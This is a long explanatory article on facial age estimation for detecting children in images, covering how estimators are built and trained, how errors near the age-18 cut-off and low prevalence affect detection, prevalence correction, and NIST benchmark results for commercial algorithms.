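# Estimating age from faces to detect children: accuracy limits and the ethics of classifying minors automatically

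## What a face-based age estimate is, and how it stands in for a child's presence

Facial age estimation predicts a person's age from an image of their face without trying to identify them. Face recognition, by contrast, compares two images to decide whether they show the same person. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, their report on tests of age estimation software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An age estimator needs only one image, which the operator can delete after getting the estimate.

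Shops and websites use age-estimation software to check whether customers are old enough for alcohol or adult content, and police and platforms use it to search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Other uses include scrambling children's faces in CCTV footage, estimating the ages of asylum seekers without papers, and removing pictures of children from image generators' training data. In several of these tasks, the operator wants to know whether a picture shows a child, not the person's age in years, and uses the age estimate as a proxy.

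### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a photograph from a school sports day shows a man of forty facing the camera, with his sixteen-year-old daughter beside him. Behind them, a seven-year-old boy is running away, so only his back is visible. A platform wants to know whether the picture shows a minor, meaning a person under 18. The correct answer is yes, because both the daughter and the boy are minors.

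A face detector first scans the picture and draws a box around each face it finds. It marks the father and the daughter, but the boy's face isn't visible, so it doesn't mark him, and no later step can add him. Most methods for finding minors in images rely on faces in this way, according to *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025).

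The software then cuts out each face and straightens it. In *DEX*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015) describe this stage for a system that won a 2015 age-estimation competition. They ran the detector on copies of the picture rotated from −60 to 60 degrees in five-degree steps, kept the strongest detection and turned that face upright. They added a margin of 40% of the face's width and height on every side, because the extra context improved the estimates, and squeezed the result to 256 by 256 pixels. A "face" in this literature can therefore include hair, ears and part of a collar.

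An estimator now assigns an age to each crop. Some systems return a single number; Amazon's commercial service Rekognition, which Kireev and colleagues tested, returns a range. Say it gives 36 to 44 for the father and 16 to 22 for the daughter. Someone still has to turn these ranges into a yes or a no, and Kireev and colleagues tried two rules with a cut-off of 18:

- Under the min-range rule, the image shows a child if the lower end of any face's range is below 18. The daughter's lower end is 16, so the label is "child".
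- Under the mid-range rule, the image shows a child if the midpoint of any face's range is below 18. Her midpoint is 19, so the label is "no child".

The picture and the estimates are the same in both cases.

Under either rule, one young-looking face is enough to label the whole image "child", so a picture of many adults is more likely to be mislabelled. If the software wrongly puts each adult below the cut-off one time in twenty, and the mistakes are independent, it will label a picture of ten adults "child" about 40% of the time. Researchers have handled images with no detected face in two ways, neither based on evidence about who is in the picture. Kireev and colleagues counted these images as showing no child. Rothe and colleagues, who had to produce an age for every competition entry, fed the entire picture to the network instead.

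The final label is thus reliable only if the child's face is visible, the detector finds it, the age estimate is close, and the cut-off suits the question. The failures that Rothe and colleagues print include a person whom observers judged to be 11 and the software estimated to be 26, and another judged to be 15 and estimated to be 27. They attribute such failures mainly to the detector, which found no face or picked the wrong one from the background, and to poor pictures, such as dark or old photographs. A label can also be right by luck. For example, the sports-day picture gets the correct label under the min-range rule although the software missed the most obvious child in it.

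Online age checks use a shorter and easier version of the process. One person faces the camera and can usually try again if the first picture is bad. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land, these checks also use "liveness" detection, which image searches lack, to test whether a living person or a printed photograph is in front of the camera.

### Which age?

"Age" can mean four things here. Chronological age is the time since birth, and only a record can establish it. Apparent age is how old a person looks to observers. Physical maturity is how far the body has developed. Legal minority is a status that the law attaches to chronological age, in most jurisdictions until 18. All four agree for most seven-year-olds, but they start to diverge in the teens.

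If a sixteen-year-old looks 21, an estimator that returns 21 has described her appearance well but is wrong about her legal status. Better software would not necessarily fix this, since the misleading evidence is in her face. Hanaoka and colleagues give an example of an adult whose face misleads estimators, the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. They ran age estimators on nearly 2,000 of the pictures. All six algorithms in the original evaluation overestimated his age, typically by around five years, and the gap often persisted for the whole period. The estimates also fluctuated from one day to the next. Hanaoka and colleagues do not know why the algorithms overestimate his age, and they leave open whether neural networks can draw information about age from photographs that people cannot.

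Whether it is a mistake to classify a twenty-year-old who looks 16 as a child depends on the use. A website that turns him away has made a mistake, but a moderator who flags his picture when screening for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may not have, because many jurisdictions include apparent age in the legal definition of such material. Kireev and colleagues cite this as a reason for telling their annotators to judge by appearance alone and not look up who was in the picture. The annotators chose "child" if they thought it more likely than not that at least one person shown was under 18.

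A generated person, a cartoon character or a statue has no birth date, so it can have only an apparent age. This matters because some countries, including the UK, prohibit AI-generated abuse images whether or not a real child is involved. If the person in such an image is generated, there is no true age to compare with the estimate.

Physical maturity gets less attention in this literature. The work that comes closest to addressing it is *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025). Drawing on their work with police forces, the researchers want to separate prepubescent, pubescent and adult people, and they translate these stages into age thresholds of 12, 15, and 18 or 21, the same for both sexes. These thresholds match physical development only roughly. An eleven-year-old well into puberty would be correctly classified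 as under 12 but wrongly treated as prepubescent.

Legal age limits also vary by purpose. A nineteen-year-old in the United States is an adult but is too young to buy alcohol in most of the country, so a cut-off of 18 would wrongly clear her to buy it there. Some public collections of face images can't be used to tell minors from adults because they label ages in bands that include both, such as 10–19 or 15–20.

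An estimator learns to predict whichever of these ages its training labels record, and the labels vary in source and reliability. In *Toward Ethical Facial Age Estimation*, a paper mainly about whether estimators can be trained without children's images, Petrucci, Ribeiro and Avila (2026) describe how six common datasets got their labels. The compilers of AFAD, a set of profile pictures from a Chinese social network, subtracted each user's birth date from the upload date, so a user who posted an old picture has a label that is too high. The labels in CACD2000 come from celebrities' birth years and the dates of images found through search engines. Some of the labels in UTKFace are themselves estimates.

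APPA-REAL is the useful exception, because it gives both a real and an apparent age for each of its 7,591 images. The apparent age is the average of about 38 people's guesses. Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, trained models on these guesses and put the typical disagreement between observers at a standard deviation of 4.2 years. The average guess tracks real age fairly well overall, but people tend to guess too high for the young and too low for the old. An estimator trained on their guesses should pick up the same bias, which would push its estimates for seventeen-year-olds towards adulthood.

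### How estimators learn

Nearly all current estimators are neural networks. A developer usually starts with a network already trained on a large set of general images, then trains it further on faces labelled with ages until its outputs are close to the labels. The main approaches differ in the form of the output and in how training penalises errors.

In direct regression, the network outputs a single number, the age in years. Training reduces the gap between that number and the labeled age, often by minimizing the average squared gap.

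In classification each year is a separate category. Rothe and colleagues used 101 of them, from 0 to 100, and the network spreads a probability over the whole list. Plain classification takes no account of order: if the label is 17, putting all the probability on 18 incurs the same penalty as putting it all on 60. To get from the probabilities to an age, one can take the most probable year, or do as DEX does and compute the expected value, which multiplies each year by its probability and adds up the results:

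estimated age = Σ (year × probability of that year)

Suppose the network gives the daughter in the photograph these probabilities:

| Year | Probability | Year × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| 17 | 0.30 | 5.10 |
| 18 | 0.15 | 2.70 |
| 19 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 3.75 |
| Total | 1.00 | 18.15 |

Her estimated age is 18.15, so a cut-off of 18 classifies her as an adult. But the most probable single year is 17, and the probabilities below 18 add up to 60%. A modest chance that she is 25 raises the average above 18. The expected value is a sensible estimate of someone's age, but it can fall on the less likely side of 18.

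Label distribution methods train a model to spread probability across neighbouring ages, whereas ordinary classification trains it to put all the probability on one. For a 17-year-old's face, the target might be 40% on 17, 25% each on 16 and 18, and 5% each on 15 and 19. Neighbouring ages then count as nearly right, which suits ageing because it is gradual.

Ordinal ranking estimates age through a series of yes-or-no questions: is this person older than 0, older than 1, older than 2, and so on. The estimate is the number of yeses, so someone aged 17 should get a yes for every question up to "older than 16" and a no after that. Independent answers can contradict each other (older than 18 but not older than 15). Petrucci and colleagues list later versions, CORAL and CORN, that aim to keep the answers consistent.

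Researchers have put a lot of effort into these variations, apparently with little benefit. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) changed only the output layer and training penalty of one standard network. Three of the specialised methods beat plain classification when the network was trained from scratch, but none did so by a statistically significant margin when it had already been trained on other images. Performance depended more on how the software aligned and cropped the face, the image resolution, the type of network and, above all, the amount of prior training data. Every method also did significantly worse on datasets it had not been trained on.

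The older DEX results are consistent with this. When trained on only general images and a few thousand competition photographs, direct regression missed apparent age by 5.0 years on average and the expected-value method by 6.1. After further training on about 260,000 pictures of celebrities, the errors fell to 3.5 and 3.2 years. The extra pictures made far more difference than the choice of method, and the expected-value method was more accurate only after they were added. An estimator's training photographs are therefore a better basis for choosing it than the family of methods it belongs to.

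A developer can also train the network to answer directly whether a person is under a legal age limit. Gaul and colleagues add four yes-or-no outputs to their network, for under 12, under 15, under 18 and under 21, alongside an ordinary age estimate. They find these outputs more reliable than comparing the estimate with a cut-off. Hanaoka and colleagues found no such advantage in the commercial software they tested in NIST's first round. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. PPC Land reports that five of the six developers in that round built their yes-or-no function by calling their age estimator, so the round hardly tested networks trained to answer the question directly.

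### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers questions about them in text. To estimate an age, the user gives it a picture and a prompt such as "How old is this person? Reply with a number", and the model generates the digits as it would any other text. Researchers call this "zero-shot" use because nobody has trained the model for the task. The user can also ask "Is there a child in this picture?", which removes the need for a face detector and in principle lets the model take account of a small body or a school uniform. This question also removes the explicit age cut-off, so what counts as a child depends on the wording of the question and on what the model learned in training.

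These models now outperform the specialised estimators, but it is not always clear that they base their estimates on how old a face looks. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes an "identity shortcut", in which the model recognises the person and recalls an age. Google's Gemma 3 gave an age of 50 for a photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32, close to his age when the model's training data ended. Adding heavy visual noise did not change that answer, but it moved the model's estimate for an unknown person from 25 to 60.

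To measure the effect, Imgrund and colleagues compared six vision-language models with a specialised estimator that had probably seen few celebrities in training. They checked how much wider the gap between each model and the estimator was on celebrities the model could name than on randomly chosen pictures. The difference was 1.45 years for Gemini 3 Flash, 1.16 for Gemma 3 and under half a year for the other four. These averages are modest, and few children in ordinary pictures are famous. The worry is that a model will mistake an ordinary child for someone famous. On pictures of people who were not celebrities, the errors of the two Gemma models they plotted fell into two clusters, and they suspect that in the worse cluster the models were guessing at a name. They have firmer evidence that benchmarks can mislead, because popular test sets consist largely of celebrities and a model can therefore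 look far more resistant to bad image quality than it would be on strangers. When they adjusted the models' internal activations to suppress the shortcut, the average error fell by 10.8%.

The wording of the prompt is another source of variation, which conventional estimators do not have. *VLAgeBench* (2026) tested three models that newer ones have since surpassed (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.2 Vision) and found that all three were sensitive to how the request was phrased. Two studies that ask a model the same question in different words may therefore not be measuring quite the same thing.

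### Measuring the errors

The most common accuracy figure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss in years:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − actual age|

N is the number of images, and the vertical bars mean that the direction of the error does not count. For finding minors, direction is most of what matters. Suppose one estimator returns 15 for every seventeen-year-old and another returns 19. Both have an MAE of two years, but at a cut-off of 18 the first flags all of these minors and the second flags none. For this reason, Hanaoka and colleagues call MAE inappropriate for deciding whether someone is above a legal age, though they still use it as their primary measure of how accurate the estimates are.

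Gaul and colleagues' results show that detection of minors can improve with little change in average age error. Their full design, which also changed how they sampled training images, reduced MAE only from 4.18 to 4.07 years. With the share of missed minors held at 1%, their score for detecting under-18s rose from 0.801 to 0.857. That works out to about 56 minors in every hundred flagged faces in their test set, up from about 45.

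Two error rates describe how well a yes-or-no system works. The missed-child rate is the share of minors, or of images showing minors, that the system classes as adult or child-free. The false-alarm rate is the share of adults, or of child-free images, that it classes as minor or as showing a child. Raising the cut-off age lowers the missed-child rate but raises the false-alarm rate. To miss fewer minors, many age checks leave a buffer and use a cut-off of 25 for a legal limit of 18. The share of flagged images that really show children depends on both rates and on prevalence, the share of all images in the material that show children.

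The published names for these rates conflict. In NIST's tests, a "positive" is a person who passes as old enough, so a false positive is a minor whom the software lets through. In papers on detecting children, a "positive" is a child, so a false positive is a flagged image with no child in it. Gaul and colleagues avoid the problem by naming the mistaken output itself.

| What happened | Age checks (NIST) | Child detection in images | Forensic screening (Gaul) |
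|---|---|---|---|
| A minor classed as adult, or a child's image as child-free | False positive | False negative | False adult |
| An adult classed as minor, or a child-free image as showing a child | False negative | False positive | False minor |

In May 2026 the trade publication Biometric Update reported, in *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, that the software firm Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate in NIST's test with a cut-off of 25, at 0.017. This means that the software estimated 1.7% of the minors tested to be 25 or older. A reader used to the child-detection papers would take it to mean that the software mistakes 1.7% of adults for children.

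The two literatures also measure different things. NIST's rates are shares of people, each with a face in the frame and a recorded age. Kireev and colleagues count images, and their annotators labelled a picture "child" even where no face was visible. The boy running away at the sports day could be a missed child in a test like theirs, but he would never appear in NIST's.

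## What error does near a cut-off and when children are rare

An age estimator with an MAE of 2.5 years is good by current standards. Whether it is good enough to find minors depends on how close people's ages are to the cut-off and how many of them are minors. We can work out much of this with arithmetic before looking at any test.

### The price of a buffer

Assume that the errors are normal (they follow the bell curve) and unbiased (overestimates and underestimates balance out at every age). Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is then about 1.25 times the MAE, or 3.1 years. The chance that the software puts a person at or above a cut-off is

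chance = 1 − Φ((cut-off − true age) / 3.1)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution lying less than z standard deviations above the mean.

With a cut-off of 18, the software passes a girl aged 17.5 as an adult about 44% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 25 reduces this to about 0.8%, but the software then also places about 83% of people who have just turned 22 below the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Aged 17.5, passes | Aged 22, falls below | Aged 30, falls below |
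|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 44% | 10% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 21% | 26% | 0.07% |
| 22 | 8% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 0.8% | 83% | 6% |
| 28 | 0.04% | 97% | 26% |

Sending some adults to a second check is tolerable in a shop or online, because an adult who is estimated to be under 25 can still show a document. Hanaoka and colleagues propose two measures for this trade-off. "Inconvenience" is the share of adults whom the system sends to a second check. If adults of every age from 18 to 71 count equally, it is about 13% under the normal model for a cut-off of 25 and 19% for 28. "Ineffectiveness" is the share of minors who pass, weighted by how common each age is and how likely people of that age are to try. For illustration, Hanaoka and colleagues assume that 60% of seventeen-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of thirteen-year-olds, and they expect local analysts to replace these guesses with better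 estimates.

A search through images has no second check of this kind. The people in a photograph can't show a passport, so a cut-off of 25 labels most 22-year-olds as minors.

### Bias, heavy tails and the wrong average

Unlike the normal model's errors, real errors are usually biased, and a bias that averages out across all ages can be large for the young. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator built for Aadhaar, India's national identity system. On AgeDB, a public set of celebrity photographs, its average error was almost zero (−0.08 years), but it overestimated the ages of people under 20 by 4.8 years and underestimated those of people 60 and over by 3.7. Adding a 4.8-year overestimate to the normal model raises the 17.5-year-old's chance of passing a cut-off of 25 from 0.8% to about 19%. On Aadhaar's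 own enrolment photographs, which operators take under controlled conditions, the bias for under-20s was only 0.3 years, so a developer can't assume that the bias measured on one kind of picture holds for another.

Errors also have heavy tails, which means that very large errors are more common than in a bell curve. Suppose nine errors in ten come from a narrow bell curve (standard deviation 2.6 years) and one in ten from a wide one (8 years). The MAE is still 2.5, and the 17.5-year-old still passes a cut-off of 18 about 43% of the time. But she now passes a cut-off of 25 about 1.9% of the time, more than twice as often as before. Heavy tails therefore cause harm mostly when the operator relies on a buffer. The worst examples that Athar and colleagues show include a two-year-old estimated to be 65 and a sixteen-year-old estimated to be 75. No plausible bell curve would produce such errors,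 which they attribute to wrong labels or detections.

Bias and tails together can greatly increase the share of children who pass a cut-off. In the NIST tests by Hanaoka and colleagues, three algorithms with an MAE of 2.5 years on office portraits of young adults passed 2.7%, 5.5% and 6.4% of seventeen-year-olds at a cut-off of 25, three to eight times the model's figure. Their errors also varied more in size than normally distributed errors with the same MAE would.

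Even if the errors were normally distributed, a low MAE would not guarantee a low missed-child rate, because that rate also depends on the ages of the minors in the material. At a cut-off of 18, the estimator in the model misses about 7% of minors if their ages are spread evenly from birth to 18, 27.5% if they are all aged 14 to 17, and 44% if they are all 17, with the same MAE in each case. Athar and colleagues' missed-child rate of 5.67% at the same cut-off is therefore a poor guide to the rate for teenagers, since their test set included minors of every age. They note that the rates would be higher in a narrower age window.

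### When few images show a child

Now take a detector that catches 65% of the images showing a child and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. This is roughly how Amazon's Rekognition performed under the min-range rule in the test by Kireev and colleagues. The share of flagged images that really show a child is the detector's positive predictive value:

predictive value = (catch rate × prevalence) / (catch rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

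For a collection of 100,000 images, this works out as follows:

| Prevalence | Child images flagged | Child-free images flagged | Flagged images that show a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 11,050 | 4,150 | 73% |
| 2% | 1,300 | 4,900 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 4,995 | 1.3% |

When 2% of images show children, nearly four flags in five are wrong. The detector's error rates are the same as at 17%, but there are far more child-free images for every image of a child. To keep the predictive value at 73%, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

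The 17% is close to the prevalence in Kireev and colleagues' test set, which is that high because they filtered the images before labelling them. Child images were too rare in the original collection to make hand-labelling a random sample worthwhile, so they first ran an object detector and discarded the 58% of images in which it found no people. Anyone who runs the same software on unfiltered material should expect a different share of correct flags.

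The unflagged images, by contrast, can make the detector look better than it is. At 2% prevalence, 700 of the 93,800 unflagged images show a child. That is under 1%, but the detector has missed 35% of the images of children. For a developer who wants to keep children out of a training set, the number of missed images matters more than their share of the unflagged images.

### Correcting the count

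Researchers often estimate how many images show children by counting the images a detector flags. With the rates above, the detector would flag 6.2% of a collection in which 2% of images show a child, and 5.1% of one in which 0.1% do. If 17% showed a child, it would flag only 15.2%. The count is correct only when 12.5% of images show a child, because missed children and false alarms are then equal in number.

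Epidemiologists have had the same problem with screening tests for a long time. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave a correction:

true prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction from the fact that the flagged share equals the catch rate times the prevalence, plus the false-alarm rate times one minus the prevalence. The correction solves that equation for prevalence. For the 2% collection, it gives (0.062 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct prevalence. Machine-learning papers such as *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, call the same formula the "adjusted count".

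The correction fails if the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate, because the detector then flags the same share of a collection whatever the prevalence. It can also give impossible results, such as a prevalence of −1.7% if the detector flagged only 4% of a collection. Some researchers replace a negative result with zero, but Edwards and colleagues treat an impossible result as a sign that the assumed rates may not fit the material, which seems more useful.

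More often the estimate is possible but depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If that rate in the 2% collection is really 4% and not 5%, the estimate should be 3.6%. If it is 6%, the estimate should be 0.3%. When children are rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a small error in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimated share of children. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the validation study had measured the false-alarm rate on just 32 uninfected people. Kireev and colleagues had 8,262 child-free images, enough to reduce the corresponding standard error to about 0.4 points at 2% prevalence.

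A large test set does not help if it differs from the material to be classified. Medical researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat a test's catch and false-alarm rates as stable for practical purposes, but Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, warn that both rates typically fall when a test moves to a population where the disease is rarer. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives a reason that applies directly to age. Most tests turn a continuous trait into a yes or no, so their error rates depend on how that trait is distributed among the people tested. Assuming stable rates is unwise for age estimation, where the missed-child rate can change from 7% to 44% when only the ages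 of the minors differ.

Kireev and colleagues' filtering step shows how badly a false-alarm rate measured on one set of pictures can mislead when applied to another. About 17% of the pictures with people showed a child, so about 7% of the whole collection did, assuming that the object detector missed no children. If a face-based detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% on pictures of people and raises no false alarms on pictures without them, its false-alarm rate across the whole collection is only about 2%. A researcher who puts the 5% into the formula will estimate a prevalence of just over 2%, less than a third of the true figure.

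*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) addresses this by measuring error rates on a sample drawn in the same way as the material itself. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machinery, applies the correction separately to easy and hard groups of recordings, and a researcher could do the same with portraits, crowds and drawings. A simpler option is to label a random sample by hand. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that this gives an unbiased estimate of prevalence without a classifier, which only makes the labelling more efficient. With 2,000 images and a true share of 2%, the estimate would be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true share in 95% of samples. For many studies, a few days of labelling would be more useful than borrowing someone else's error rates, provided that the labellers can judge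 the pictures reliably.

### Many faces in one picture

So far the false-alarm rate has belonged to the image. When one young-looking face decides the label, it follows from the rate for a single face:

false-alarm rate for the image = 1 − (1 − false-alarm rate per face)^(number of adult faces)

At an error rate of 5% per face, this gives the 40% already mentioned for ten adults. The figure is 14% for three adults and over 99% for 100, the most faces that Rekognition returns for one image. To keep the figure at 5% for a picture of ten adults, the software would need an error rate of about 0.5% per face.

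The age of the adults matters as much as their number. Under the normal model with a cut-off of 18, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten 22-year-olds will be labelled a child, but practically no chance for ten 40-year-olds. A detector that works well on family albums could therefore do very badly on pictures from a university.

These figures assume independent errors. Faces in one photograph share its lighting and resolution, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the true rate for a group lower. Independence can be a good approximation when the evidence comes from different sources. Kireev and colleagues combined Rekognition with a language model that read only the captions, and labelled an image "child" if either did. The separate false-alarm rates were 5.1% and 3.3%. Independent errors would give a combined rate of 8.2%, which is what they found.

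The rule helps catch children who appear in groups, because the software needs to recognise only one of them as a minor. It doesn't help catch a teenager who is alone in a picture.

Online age checks face a similar problem if they allow retries, because a minor needs only one estimate above the cut-off. If the errors were independent, five attempts would raise the 17.5-year-old's chance of passing a cut-off of 25 from 0.8% to about 4%. In practice, a new photograph changes only part of the error. Hanaoka and colleagues found that in Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits, the estimate changed by 1.6 to 2.9 years on average from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm, but the overestimate of his age persisted. Minors who already look older than they are would therefore benefit most from retries.

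### Leaving uncertain cases undecided

A yes-or-no label treats an estimate of 18.1 the same as one of 40. Athar and colleagues tested a system that instead abstains when its estimate falls within a band around the legal age, and defers to a document check. Without a band, it classed 5.67% of minors as adults and 2.35% of adults as minors, judged by recorded birth dates. With a band of 1.8 years on either side of 18, these errors fell to 2.15% and 0.78%. Across the bands and age limits they tested, the system still decided 91% to 99% of cases.

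That last figure is largely due to a test set that ranged from infancy to age 75 and included few people near 18. They also tried a band of 2.9 years, the narrowest that kept wrongly passed minors to 1%. Under the normal model, that band would defer about 64% of people aged 17.5 and still pass 14% of them as adults. They chose the band's width using the same test data they used to report the result, and they warn that such figures are an optimistic bound on performance in use.

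A fixed band has the same width for a sharp portrait and a blurred one. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026), which estimates age from the back of the hand, avoids this by having the model predict a spread along with each age. From these the system calculates the probability that the person is at least 18, admits those above a chosen probability and sends the rest for verification. An estimate of 21 gives a probability of 93% if the standard deviation is 2 years, but 73% if it is 5 years, so a system that requires 90% would admit the person only in the first case. The method works only if the predicted spreads match the model's actual errors, and it doesn't solve the problem of prevalence. In a school with no pupils over 17, every pupil the software estimates to be 21 is a minor, whatever probability it gives.

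Abstaining also requires another way to resolve the undecided cases. An identity office can ask for a birth certificate, but a moderator with an anonymous photograph can usually only look at it again, which yields another judgement of apparent age. A band also doesn't help when the detector misses a child's face.

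## Accuracy on posed portraits with known birth dates

Under the normal model, a 17.5-year-old had a 0.8% chance of passing a cut-off of 25. Checking such a figure requires a large set of photographs of teenagers with recorded birth dates, which few organisations have. The US government has one because it photographs people who apply for visas, cross its borders or get arrested. Since 2023, NIST has used these photographs to test any age-estimation software that developers submit.

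### How NIST runs the test

Developers submit compiled programs, which NIST runs on its own machines, using photographs the developers never see. Entry is free and open to developers worldwide, but they must wait at least four months between submissions. The first results, in May 2024, covered six algorithms. By the August 2025 edition of their report, Hanaoka and colleagues had tested 33 algorithms from 20 developers. All are prototypes, so the product a website buys may differ from what NIST tested.

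The photographs come from four sources:

| Source | Photographs | People | Ages | How officials took them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | 5.7 million | 0–99 | At US consular offices in Mexico; a minority are photographs of paper prints |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 17–99 | After an arrest in the US, with standard equipment |
| Application | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | 14–98 | In US immigration offices, with good lighting, a plain background and no glasses |
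| Border | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | 14–91 | With a webcam and in a hurry, often at an angle or against a bright background |

In the slide presentation *FATE*, Hanaoka (2025) announced two more collections for that year, one covering all ages from around the world. *cognitec_001* (NIST, 2026), the May 2026 report card for an algorithm from the German firm Cognitec, still describes only the original four as the basis of the main evaluation.

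NIST takes ages from official records. It knows the birth date and the age at capture to the day for visa, application and border photographs, but only the year for mugshots, so a mugshot's recorded age can be wrong by up to a year. Nine of the 33 algorithms return ages in whole years, which slightly raises their MAE when the true age includes a fraction.

NIST scores each algorithm on MAE, the share of estimates within a given number of years of the true age, error rates at various cut-offs, and how often it fails to return an age. It also breaks the errors down by sex and region of birth, and the differences are large.

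On the visa photographs, which NIST also used in a 2014 test, the lowest MAE across all ages fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in May 2024 and 2.6 in August 2025. But even the best of the newer algorithms is more accurate than the best algorithm from 2014 on only about two-thirds of the photographs.

### Errors from infancy to adulthood

Only the visa collection includes children under 14, so everything NIST reports about young children comes from visa applicants in one country. That collection has about 1.7 million photographs of people under 18, with at least 82,000 for every year of age. The table gives the MAE in years for some of the algorithms in the August 2025 edition, each the developer's latest entry at that time.

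| Developer | Under 1 | Age 5 | Age 10 | Age 13 | Age 15 | Age 17 | Ages 18–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 1.28 | 0.74 | 1.06 | 1.73 | 2.13 | 2.20 | 2.6 |
| Cognitec | 0.87 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.01 | 2.38 | 2.48 | 2.6 |
| Idemia | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 2.47 | 2.98 | 3.5 |
| Incode | 0.32 | 1.07 | 2.84 | 3.90 | 3.52 | 2.87 | 3.7 |
| ROC | 7.75 | 6.32 | 4.59 | 4.00 | 3.63 | 3.35 | 3.9 |
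| Brno University of Technology | 0.38 | 1.35 | 3.54 | 8.89 | 11.34 | 11.74 | 10.5 |

The better algorithms are typically within about a year for a five-year-old and within two or three years for a seventeen-year-old. Regula's algorithm comes within one year of the true age for 93% of one-year-olds but only 32% of seventeen-year-olds, presumably because a face changes much more between one and five than between 15 and 19. The estimates are therefore least accurate near 18, where separating minors from adults requires the most accuracy.

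Large errors on small children don't always matter. ROC's algorithm is wrong by more than six years on average for five-year-olds, but a five-year-old whom it takes for eleven is still below a cut-off of 18. The entry from Jumio, an American identity-checking firm, has a much larger error for babies, with an MAE of 18.4 years. A baby's age can't be underestimated by much, so these errors must be overestimates, and the software's average estimate for a baby is an adult age. This matters little to a firm that checks the ages of would-be customers, but it would be a serious problem for a researcher who used the same software to find children in a collection of photographs. The software's respectable MAE of 2.9 years on mugshots of young adults would not reveal the problem.

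### How many seventeen-year-olds pass for 25

For its "Challenge 25" ranking, NIST uses the missed-child rate at a cut-off of 25. According to the notes that the American developer ROC (2024) reproduces from NIST's results page, this is the average rate across 12 groups of 17-year-olds, one for each combination of two sexes and six regions of birth. It therefore describes the minors who are hardest to catch, in a hypothetical population where the 12 groups are equally large.

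The leading rate fell quickly and then levelled off:

- In May 2024, rates on application photographs ran from 4.7% (Incode) to 35.3% (Neurotechnology), as Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reported. On border photographs the lowest was 13.0%.
- In October 2024, the French firm Idemia led with 2.4% (±1.1 percentage points) on application photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*.
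- In August 2025, Idemia's newer algorithm led with 1.9%.
- In May 2026, the German firm Dermalog led with 1.7% (±1.0), the figure that Biometric Update reported.

The margins on the October 2024 and May 2026 figures overlap, so the best software may not have improved much between those dates, but individual developers have caught up. Dermalog's previous algorithm passed 15.2% of seventeen-year-olds in the August 2025 edition.

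The leading algorithm is also unrepresentative of the field. In the August 2025 edition, the median algorithm passed 7.8% of seventeen-year-olds and the worst passed 52%, although some of these entries were old versions that their developers had since replaced. A parent or regulator who hears that age estimation misses fewer than 2% of seventeen-year-olds should ask which algorithm that figure describes.

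Younger teenagers are much easier to screen out. Idemia's 2025 algorithm passed 0.1% of fourteen-year-olds, 0.5% of fifteen-year-olds and 0.8% of sixteen-year-olds. The rate keeps rising after 17 and reaches 10.2% at age 20, which matters where the legal limit is 21.

Hanaoka and colleagues also calculated the cut-off each algorithm would need to pass no more than a given share of seventeen-year-olds. For a limit of 1%, all 33 algorithms needed a cut-off above 25. Those from Idemia and Regula needed 26, the latest one from the British firm Yoti needed 30, and the weakest needed 36. The seven-year buffer is thus a convention, and whether it is adequate depends on the software. If an operator can tolerate 5%, a cut-off of 23 would be enough for the Idemia and Regula algorithms and would inconvenience fewer young adults.

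The normal model predicts inconvenience, the share of adults sent to a second check, fairly well. For Idemia's algorithm, NIST measured 14.0% at a cut-off of 25 and 19.4% at 28, compared with the model's 13% and 19%. A very low share can result from overestimating ages, which also lets more minors pass. Viante.AI's algorithm, which tends to overestimate ages, sent only 3.6% of adults to a second check at a cut-off of 25, but it also passed 37% of seventeen-year-olds.

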